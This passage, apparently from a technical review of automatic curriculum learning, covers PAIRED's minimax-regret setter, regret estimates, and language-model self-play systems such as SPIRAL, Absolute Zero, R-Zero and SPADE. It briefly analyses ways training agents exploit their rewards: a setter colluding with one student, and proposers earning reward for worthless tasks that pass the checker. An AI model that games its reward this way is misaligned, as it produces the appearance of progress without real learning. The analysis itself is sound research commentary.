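A hostile setter would gain equally from the walled-in goal and the two detours, because the protagonist scores 0 in all three. PAIRED's setter gains most from the short detour, the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist has learned to solve it, the setter gains more from the long detour.

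In practice, each student makes several attempts at a maze, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best one. Dennis and colleagues found that this reduced noise, but it also lets the setter earn a reward when the students are equally good. If success is worth 1 and both students succeed in half their attempts, the setter's reward is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

### The minimax-regret argument

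PAIRED aims for the policy whose largest regret in any environment is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \left[ U^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta}) - U^{\theta}(\pi) \right]$$

where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for environment $\theta$. Dennis and colleagues show with a small example how this differs from preparing for the worst outcome. Policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A has the better worst case, 0 instead of −1. But choosing A could mean missing out on 100, while choosing B can cost at most 1, so minimising the largest regret favours B.

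They also proved that when the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated, a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose solving a maze earns between 80 and 100, and failing earns between 0 and 10. A policy that solves every solvable maze has a regret of at most 20, whereas failing a solvable maze gives a regret of at least 70. The policy with the smallest maximum regret therefore cannot fail any solvable maze.

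This guarantee assumes that a single policy can solve every solvable maze and that the gap between success and failure is larger than the variation within either. It also assumes that training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the setter and antagonist could not do better against the protagonist even by changing their policies together. Without that last condition, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which means little if the antagonist is weak. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent training may never converge.

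In their experiments, the shortest route to the goal grew longer over the course of training, and so did the routes that the students could complete. With a hostile setter or random walls, the completed routes did not keep growing in this way. The researchers then tested the protagonists in mazes that people had designed:

| Training method | Success in Labyrinth | Success in Maze |
|---|---|---|
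| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Hostile setter | 10% | 0% |
| Random walls | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's protagonists still failed in most attempts, and each figure comes from only 50 trials across five training runs. In easier test mazes with scattered blocks, random training also worked well. A test with a one-legged hopping robot showed the incentive problem more directly. Once the setters could push on the robot's joints at full strength, the hostile setter drove the robot's reward to zero, while PAIRED's setter kept the task possible.

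### Easy tasks that favour the antagonist

The difference between the two students' performance can reflect their habits as well as the difficulty of the task. If the antagonist happens to take left-hand bends better, a simple track full of left-hand bends earns the setter a reward. Jiang found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Dharna and colleagues describe this as collusion, since the setter is supposed to test both students fairly but gains by helping one of them.

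*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tested two remedies. The first was to reward the setter and the students for more random choices. The second was to train the students to imitate each other, which should reduce differences between them that come only from habit. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as methods that replay high-scoring levels.

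### Regret is hard to estimate

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible policy for each level, which nobody has in a complex environment, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes. Many later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the student's value network, which predicts how much reward the student will earn. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two most common estimates favour levels that are too easy.

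The first, positive value loss, counts only cases where the student does better than predicted. If the network predicts a return of 0.6 and the student earns 1, the level scores about 0.4. If the student earns 0, the negative difference counts as zero, so the level scores zero even though it exposed a weakness. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the student's best return so far on the level with the network's predictions. It works only if the student has already done well on the level at least once, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

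Mead and colleagues' own estimate subtracts the return the student got from the highest return the network predicted at any point. If the predicted return rises to 0.8 when the student sees a key, but the student never uses the key and earns 0, the estimated regret is about 0.8. This estimate outperformed the earlier ones in their experiments, but it brings back the impossible-task problem, because the network may predict success in a level that nobody can solve. They therefore score any level the student has never solved as zero, which also excludes solvable levels until the student first succeeds by luck.

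*TRACED* (2025) also criticises methods that rely on value loss alone and argues that information about how the environment changes from step to step could improve the estimate.

### Why setters learn slowly

A setter that builds a maze with 25 blocks makes 27 choices, including the start and the goal, but gets only one reward, after the students have tried the maze. It must learn from that reward which choices mattered, even though the students may never have seen some of the blocks. According to Jiang, the original PAIRED results took 3 billion training steps, while Jiang's own comparison of methods in similar mazes stopped at 250 million.

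Mead and colleagues shortened the delay by generating the maze as the student explores it. The setter adds only the part that has just come into view and soon receives a reward for it. Blocks that the student would never have seen no longer add noise, and the student's varied routes produce more varied mazes. Combined with the new regret estimate, this method outperformed existing ones, and its advantage grew with maze size. It requires an environment that the student sees only part of at a time.

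### Models that inspect the learner

A pretrained model can identify an agent's weaknesses without first learning to do so from rewards. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces the recent use of language models to propose and solve problems back to Alice and Bob. Researchers have also used pretrained models to set tasks in games and robotics.

*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* uses a video-language model to train teams in StarCraft battles. After each stage, the model receives a recording of one battle, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next task. In one case, the agents lost every battle but came close to winning with a good strategy, which a score based only on wins would not have shown. The model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose to about 80%.

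The researchers then trained the agents further on three maps that no curriculum had included. The table shows the final win rates:

| How the curriculum chose tasks | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and text | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| At random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Positive value loss | 4% | 0% | 3% |
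| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No curriculum | 40% | 4% | 16% |

The video helped a great deal on the second map. On the other two, the difference between the video-based curriculum and a random one was within the uncertainty of five runs. Using the regret estimates gave worse results than using no curriculum, so a poor measure of difficulty can hurt learning.

In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the learner redesigns its own environment. A small language model plans routes for several agents on a grid, where they must avoid holes and collisions. After each round of training, it reads a summary of its failures and sets the mix of map sizes, the number of holes and the share of maps where an agent has to wait for another. On tests with three agents, 51.7% of its plans were valid, compared with 40.4% after training on a random configuration. The trained model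 also designed better environments than the original model did, although it was rewarded only for planning routes.

Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, return to Alice and Bob. Bob is a language-model system that writes a program to control a robot arm, and Alice is another language model that reads the program and records of its runs. If the program locates an object only at the start, for example, Alice can propose moving the object partway through. Bob then revises the program, and the system keeps the revision only if it does better in the new scene and no worse in any earlier one. Each of Alice's proposals receives a score:

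$$U = (1 - s_0)\,\max(0,\; s_{\text{end}} - s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the program's success rate in the new scene before the revision, and $s_{\text{end}}$ is its success rate two cycles later. A scene where success rises from 20% to 80% scores $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Impossible scenes and scenes the program has already mastered both score 0 because the program can't improve on them, so the formula excludes both without a second student.

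When an existing system played Bob, Alice raised its average success rate in unfamiliar scenes from 60.7% to 80.6%. In a smaller comparison, Alice's scenes added 14.8 percentage points, while random scenes made almost no difference. When Alice could see the runs but not the code, the gain was only 2.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading the program, which Alice could not do if the policy were an ordinary neural network. In trials on a real robot arm where the researchers hid the object from a camera or moved its target, the revised program succeeded in 34 of 40 and the original in none.

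By the working test, all three of these curricula are designed. As instructed, the models examine evidence of what the learner can do and choose tasks on that basis. Yoo and colleagues do not train Alice on the scores but include them in its next prompt. In a second version, where Alice proposes related tasks instead of disruptions, it judges difficulty explicitly by testing several candidates and preferring the failed one that seems to need the smallest change to the code. The Alice of 2017 and PAIRED's setter are closer to the implicit end, because they never compare candidate tasks by difficulty before choosing. But their rewards were designed to include a measure of difficulty, so the resulting order of tasks is less of a by-product than it was in hide-and-seek.

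## Does self-play give language models a working curriculum?

A language model can train against itself by playing games against a copy, as AlphaZero did, or by writing problems and learning to solve them. The second approach descends from asymmetric self-play, in which one agent, Alice, sets tasks for another, Bob. Either way, researchers hope that the tasks will get harder as the model improves, so that people don't have to keep writing new ones.

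### Three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The training contains no mathematics or science problems, but the researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

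Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to only 39.7%. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent. Performance collapsed when the learner trained against a random player. When it trained against a fixed language model, performance improved at first and then levelled off. Against one such model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. In self-play, the learner won 51–52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, at every stage the researchers checked.

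They take this steady win rate as confirmation of an adaptive curriculum, but it shows only that the opponents stayed evenly matched. Two players who had both stopped improving would also win about half their games. The games also leave little room for a long sequence of challenges, since perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw and Kuhn poker has few strategies to discover. The model may have gained more from practising careful reasoning on problems with a clear outcome than from facing increasingly strong opponents.

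Self-play also needed a correction for player position, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL subtracts from each result the average for that game and position. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

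### More games, and a stronger teacher

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 more zero-sum games. Generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong rules, so a second model from a different family writes its own version from the same description. If the two versions ever produce different winners, the program rejects the game. The new games and SPIRAL's three, with many changes to their rules, size and notation, produced 336 variants.

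The training has two stages. The model first imitates games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, has played against itself, and then plays against its own copy. The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
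| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the gain came from imitation, during which the model faced no opponent. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating the same amount of play from SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6%, and imitating solutions to problems unrelated to games gave 60.8%. With the number of example games held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

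Li and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's self-play method on its original three games after the imitation stage. It added 1.9 points, compared with 10.5 in SPIRAL, where the model had no imitation stage. The benchmarks differ, but the smaller gain suggests that imitation and self-play teach many of the same things.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks to play board games, converted the networks' search records into written explanations, and trained language models on the text. Qwen3-4B-Base never played a game during training, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. A gain in mathematics after training on games is therefore weak evidence that a curriculum of opponents caused the gain.

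### Problems that a model writes for itself

In the second design, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model for both roles and Python as the checker:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program to get the output. It discards the task if the program fails, uses a forbidden package or gives a different output the second time.
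3. The solver has to work out the missing part: the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program itself. Python checks the answer.

The only problem the researchers supplied was a trivial program that returns its input. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder averaged 50.4% on mathematics and coding benchmarks, up from 40.2%. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6%.

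In an ablation by Zhao and colleagues on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, full training raised the model's average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When they rewarded the model only for solving problems, and not for proposing good ones, it still reached 45.4%, so rewarding the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8%, so variety seems to have mattered more here than learning to aim for the right difficulty.

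*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts two separate models, a challenger and a solver, from the same base and trains them in turn. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, without a code checker. This allows questions that no program could check, but the label can be wrong. Without any human-written problems, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning, compared with the same model before training.

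### What difficulty the reward favours

Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. The proposer's rewards in the two systems, leaving out penalties for repetition and bad formatting, are

$$r_{\text{AZ}} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0 < p < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{RZ}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
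|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero gives the highest reward to problems that the solver gets right half the time. In Absolute Zero, the reward rises as the solver's success rate $p$ falls, but a problem with no successes earns nothing. Because the program estimates $p$ from only a few attempts, problems that are almost impossible usually earn nothing too. With eight attempts, for example, the expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 26%.

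The exact peak may not matter much, because GRPO can learn from any problem that gets a mix of right and wrong answers. With eight attempts at a problem, the solver gets such a mix 99% of the time if its success rate is 0.5, and 90% of the time if it is 0.25.

R-Zero estimates the solver's success rate on a question using $p$, the share of the solver's answers that match its most common one. If the solver always gives the same wrong answer, R-Zero treats the question as fully mastered.

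SPIRAL's curriculum is implicit by the working test because it doesn't measure how hard a game is. The proposer systems are closer to designed curricula because their rewards depend on difficulty. R-Zero also discards questions outside a fixed range of agreement, so its curriculum is designed.

### Bringing in outside material

A model that generates problems from memory can draw only on what it has already learned. In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver must answer it without seeing the document. The challenger's reward is highest when half the solver's answers are correct and falls slowly on either side, to 0.82 of the maximum at a success rate of 25% or 75%. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer-solver design to agents that search for information, and reports that they match or beat strong supervised systems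 without using curated questions and answers.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these systems on nine benchmarks. Their own method, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and trains the solver on a mix of human-written and generated problems.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
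|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| SPICE | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| R-Few, 5% of a human dataset | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner, the whole dataset | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The two systems that use outside material did better than the two that don't. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the researchers ran R-Zero themselves but took the results for Absolute Zero and SPICE from an earlier paper. For the smaller model, training on the full dataset of 232,000 problems was still clearly best.

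### Writing whole environments

Some tasks require a model to act over many steps, such as querying a database and then changing a record. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that major laboratories have considered spending over $1 billion a year on environments for training models on such tasks. These reports show demand for tasks, but not that the laboratories use self-play to create them.

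In SPADE, one model both designs environments and learns to act in them. As designer, it reads a passage from a collection of documents, looks at earlier environments that proved useful, and writes a new one as a Python program, along with a hint that must not give away the answer. The agent then tries the environment with and without the hint. The difference estimates regret:

$$r = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}$$

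In one task about audio, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. As in PAIRED, impossible and mastered tasks both have regret near zero, but the hinted agent replaces the antagonist. In practice, regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the agent's win rate and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%.

Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on generated games and compared several sources of environments. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks that none of the environments came from:

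| Source of environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% |
| A fixed set that the same model wrote in advance | 51.4% |
| A fixed set that GPT-5.5 wrote in advance | 53.0% |
| RLVE, a set that people built with adjustable difficulty | 53.0% |
| SPADE without its memory of earlier environments | 53.2% |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5% |
| SPADE without designer training or memory | 40.5% |
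| Full SPADE | 58.3% |

The full system beat the best fixed set by 5.3 points. This is better evidence for an adaptive curriculum than a comparison with the untrained model, although Liu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each SPADE variant using the same benchmarks they report. The 40.5% result is harder to interpret because that variant lacks two components at once. It did far worse than training on a fixed set generated by the same model, which shows that self-generated training can do harm, but not how much the designer's training contributes by itself.

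The same method also improved models' use of software tools. On ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0% to 75.9%. Here the model was compared with published results from other systems, which had used different training data and budgets.

### Choosing a difficulty instead of writing a problem

*The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026) presents self-play as a pursuit. An "evader" selects a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a hand-written program generates a task at that level. The "pursuer", which combines a planning model and an acting model, tries to solve it. The evader's reward is $\min(p, 1-p)$ minus a penalty for repetition. Without the penalty, this is half of R-Zero's formula, so it favours the same difficulty.

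The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on three kinds of task: questions about family relationships in an invented world (PhantomWiki), instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) and logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic). They then tested it on new examples of each:

| Training | PhantomWiki | IFEval | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 63.0% | 11.6% |
| Curated tasks | 43.3% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
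| Self-generated tasks, fixed after the first round | 37.5% | 58.4% | 13.9% |
| R-Zero | 50.8% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| Pursuit-evasion | 65.8% | 61.2% | 16.9% |

Pursuit-evasion was the best training method on all three tasks, but it left the model slightly worse on IFEval than before training. Removing the learned evader lowered the three-task average from 48.0% to 37.4%, a much larger effect than Zhao and colleagues found when they stopped rewarding their proposer. One likely reason is that the evader controls difficulty directly, using a scale that people built. The curriculum is therefore a designed one, and less ambitious than inventing problems from scratch.

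### Do the problems get harder?

When Yu, Chen and Tan tracked R-Zero on PhantomWiki, the difficulty of its tasks stayed roughly constant. Descriptions of self-play systems often assume that difficulty rises. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), for example, describes R-Zero's training as a curriculum in which question difficulty and the solver's ability "advance together".

The evader's curriculum worked by finding a suitable difficulty rather than by progressing from easy tasks to hard ones. Its first tasks were too hard, and the pursuer solved far fewer than half of them. The evader then lowered the average difficulty, which brought the success rate closer to half, while the pursuer's score on new tasks rose from about 27% to 65.8%.

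SPADE provides the best evidence of tasks becoming more demanding. During training, the share of its physics environments that stated the necessary formula at the outset fell from 25% to 5%. The average number of distinct reward levels per environment rose from 3.7 to 5.8, so later environments distinguished more degrees of success. The designer's instructions stayed the same and the documents showed no trend, so Liu and colleagues attribute these changes to the designer's training.

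A hidden formula is only an indirect sign of difficulty. A direct test would run an early version of the agent in both early and late environments and compare its success in each. Plappert and colleagues ran a similar test with their robot arm, trying different versions of Bob on goals from different versions of Alice.

SPADE's designer also usually missed its target, which was to make environments that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time. By the end of training, only about a third met that target, counting unfilled places in each batch as misses. That was still better than the reduced versions of the system, where the share declined or collapsed.

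### Plateaus and repetition

Yu and colleagues report in the R-Few paper that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often soon stop improving and can even get worse. They attribute this to concept drift, in which the model trains on its own errors and becomes more confident in them, and diversity collapse, in which its questions converge on a few familiar types. R-Few counters both with human examples, and it kept improving after R-Zero had levelled off. With 1% of the human dataset, about 2,300 problems, the larger model averaged 55.1%, compared with 53.7% under R-Zero.

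In SPADE, performance peaked after about 111 training steps when either the documents or the memory was removed, and after about 175 with the fixed GPT-5.5 set. The full system was still performing well late in its 400-step run. The documents and memory therefore delayed the plateau, but the run was too short to show that they prevented it.

Repetition was most obvious when SPADE's designer had no documents to read. At one point, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Each 100 environments contained only 4 effectively distinct ones, compared with 68 when the designer had documents.

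*Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains that R-Zero instead groups the questions in a batch by similar wording and lowers the reward for repetition. This can miss a repeated problem when the story around it changes. The pursuit-evasion method compares features of the task, such as the dimensions of a logic grid, but someone has to choose those features. Liu and colleagues report another researcher's finding that models learned to exploit explicit diversity rewards, while conditioning on documents worked the longest.

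Variety does not guarantee useful tasks. The SPADE variant that scored 40.5% still had documents, and its environments were as diverse as the full system's.

### Wrong answers as labels

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but the solver answers 12 in six out of ten attempts and 15 in the other four. R-Zero records 12 as the label, so training rewards the wrong answers and discourages the correct ones. The challenger earns a reward of $1 - 2\,|0.6 - 0.5| = 0.8$ for the question, which encourages it to write similar ones.

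A reliable outside check avoids this. Absolute Zero gets its answers by running code, and SPICE takes them from documents, but neither method suits every kind of question. *Beyond Uncertainty* uses several versions of the solver and rewards the challenger for questions on which they disagree. This gives the challenger more information than one solver's uncertainty, but versions of the same model may make the same mistake. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver. The judge adds another source of feedback, but it can also be wrong.

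The solver's uncertainty is also a poor measure of what a problem teaches. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that, for models that use tools while looking at images, a question can confuse the solver without requiring the tool the solver is supposed to practise.

### Tasks that pass the checker but teach nothing

A proposer can earn reward for a worthless task. For example, it could write a program that scrambles a long number, and the solver would have to say whether the result is odd or even. Guessing works half the time, so R-Zero's formula would give the task the maximum reward of 1, and Absolute Zero's would give it 0.5. Absolute Zero's test for randomness wouldn't reject the program, because it always gives the same output for the same number. A general hint wouldn't help the solver, so the regret part of SPADE's reward would be zero, but the task could still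 earn the 60% of the reward that depends on win rate.

Other safeguards limit what a proposer can change. In GameSmith, the generated code decides whether a move is legal and who has won, but it can't alter the code that turns the result into a reward. When Absolute Zero's solver has to write a program from examples, Python tests the program on examples the solver hasn't seen, so memorising the visible ones isn't enough. SPADE checks that its tool-use tasks can be completed before the agent trains on them.

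Evaluation errors can also inflate scores. Yu, Chen and Tan found that an instruction to one of the models in their ZebraLogic test contained the solved puzzle. On 300 puzzles, a model trained with R-Zero scored 68.0% with the solution present and 6.0% without it. Their published comparison uses the corrected test. A system with several roles needs each role's instructions checked for leaked answers, because a leak can look like a large gain in reasoning.

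### New ability or better use of old ability

Pretraining gives a model many skills that it doesn't use consistently, and self-play might simply make it use them more often. Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Self-play raised Qwen2.5-7B to 46.8%, almost the same as the 46.7% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to follow instructions. SPIRAL also improved models less when they had already had further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points and a model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4, compared with 10.5 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

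The pursuit-evasion method also started from an instruction-trained model. It more than doubled the model's PhantomWiki score, but the average on nine benchmarks outside the training tasks rose only from 34.1% to 34.7%. The method evidently improved the model on the practised tasks but had little effect on its general reasoning.

Other results are harder to explain as training generally bringing out skills the model already had. If any reward were enough to do that, training against a random opponent should have helped in SPIRAL, but performance collapsed. SPADE added 8.1 points to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while a fixed set of environments written by the same model added only 1.2. The gains were uneven. The score rose from 45.0% to 63.3% on one set of generated mathematics puzzles, but only from 61.5% to 62.8% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Liu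 and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express.

The main scores in these studies mostly measure how often a single attempt succeeds, which can rise even if the model gains no new ability. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts before training and 60% afterwards, the improvement is large and useful, but the original model already had a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. It would be stronger evidence of new ability if the trained model solved problems that the original model failed in hundreds of attempts.

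## Does an easy-to-hard order arise without bonuses or opponents?

The self-play systems for language models are largely designed to supply problems of the right difficulty. But a model can also progress from easy problems to hard ones on a fixed collection that contains both, and a robot arm can learn to reach, then push, then lift while practising a single difficult goal. Any claim that a bonus or an opponent produced a curriculum therefore needs a comparison with training that uses neither.

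### Why a fixed mixture can act as a curriculum

GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm, learns only from differences in score within a group of answers. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores 0.75 above the group average and each wrong one 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every difference is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) leaves such problems out of its analysis for this reason.

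| Model's success rate on the problem | Chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The program draws all three problems equally often, but nearly all the learning comes from the middle one. If practice on that problem also raises the success rate on the hardest one from 0.1% to 5%, the hardest problem's chance of producing a mixed group rises to 34%. The problems the model learns from become harder over time, although nothing selects them.

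This works only if skill on one problem carries over to the next. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests this on a path-finding puzzle. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from its centre, and must give the path to the end of one branch. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the version with ten branches of ten nodes each.

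Four training methods failed on this version, including one that encouraged varied answers and two that gave credit for individual steps. The credit for a step depended on whether some model could finish the puzzle from that point, so it was zero wherever every attempt failed. When a stronger model estimated the credit, about half the steps received a signal, but the trained model still failed and often wrote repetitive nonsense.

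Adding an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five nodes solved the problem, with no change to the learning algorithm. Two other easy versions did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly without backtracking. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three easy versions with the hard one, the model learned to solve them all.

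The result covers one puzzle and one model, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several of the methods. Still, easier problems worked in this case where a diversity incentive failed.

### A theory of the relay

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, explains mathematically when progress moves from one level of difficulty to the next. The task resembles rearranging a row of cards by following a list of $L$ instructions, where $L$ is the level of difficulty. The model is given the starting arrangement and must work out the final one. It earns a reward of 1 only if its answer is correct.

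The model is a much simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One part can already carry out any single instruction and stays fixed during training. The other part, called attention, has to learn which instruction to use at each step. At first it weights every instruction in the list equally.

Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the model makes the correct move at a given step, minus the probability of any one move that isn't in the list. If there are $d$ possible arrangements, the expected reward is approximately

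$$J_L \approx \frac{1}{d} + \left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L$$

and the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The factor $\Delta^L$ is tiny when the model is unlikely to complete every step, and $1-\Delta$ is tiny when it has almost nothing left to learn. The table gives their product for three lengths, using the same $\Delta$ for each, although in the model $\Delta$ is lower for longer lists.

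| $\Delta$ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, only the five-step problems have a useful signal. By the time training on these has raised $\Delta$ to 0.9, the 15-step problems have a signal about a third as strong, so they can drive learning before the signal from the shorter ones fades. Huang, Wen and colleagues call this a relay. If the next level up were 45 steps, its signal would still be nearly 70 times weaker than that of the five-step problems. Further progress would depend almost entirely on the five-step problems, whose own signal would be fading.

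Training on a single length provably works up to a critical length $C$, which depends on the part of the network that is already trained. Beyond $2C$, the initial signal shrinks exponentially with length, and the model does no better than chance. Supervised training, which corrects every step, can still learn these longer problems.

A mixture of lengths can get past this barrier. Suppose each length is $R$ times the one before. If $R$ is large, in the sense that it grows with $d$, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is roughly

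$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,C-1}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest length and $\eta$ the size of each training update. If $R$ stays moderate, the wait is shorter by a factor of at least about $d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}$. Once progress becomes visible, the model masters the new length quickly in both cases. Large gaps therefore produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps, a pattern known as grokking.

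### Multiplication with more and more digits

Huang, Wen and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network that closely matched it. When trained on problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45, the network progressed from one length to the next. With lengths of 5 and 35, reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout. That run shows the predicted plateau but not the jump that should follow.

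They then trained two language models to multiply numbers with $N$ digits each. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on a single value of $N$, its accuracy rose above 90% within 100 updates for three or four digits, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates for five. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned four, five and six digits in separate runs, and each run also improved its results on nearby lengths.

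| Model | Smooth mixture (digits) | Mixture with large gaps (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With the smooth mixtures, accuracy rose for one length after another, with some progress even on the hardest. With the large gaps, accuracy went through long plateaus and never rose above zero on the hardest length. The comparison is most convincing for the smaller model, because both of its mixtures go up to nine digits. Only a seventh of the problems in its smooth mixture had nine digits, compared with a third in the other, so extra practice on the hardest problems can't explain the better result. The larger model's mixtures differed in their hardest problems as well as in their gaps.

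### What the theorem depends on

The theorem's most important assumption is that a harder problem needs the same skill applied more times, so practice on a short list directly improves performance on a long one. The theorem also assumes that the model can already carry out each instruction almost perfectly, and that a correct final answer nearly always comes from following the right steps.

The proof rules out shortcuts by requiring the instructions to form a non-abelian simple group. "Non-abelian" means that the order of the instructions can change the result, and "simple" means that the group can't be broken down into smaller ones in a certain sense. The small-network experiment used a cyclic group, in which order makes no difference, so it tests the predicted behaviour outside the theorem's conditions. Huang, Wen and colleagues argue that the cyclic group creates few shortcuts at the lengths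 they used. They also acknowledge that hard problems in practice may need rarer skills, or planning and search, which the theory doesn't cover.

Ordinary mathematics problems differ in exactly these ways, and there the relay is less reliable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of competition problems, or on only its easy or hard part. The table shows pass@128 on three sets of test problems:

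| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
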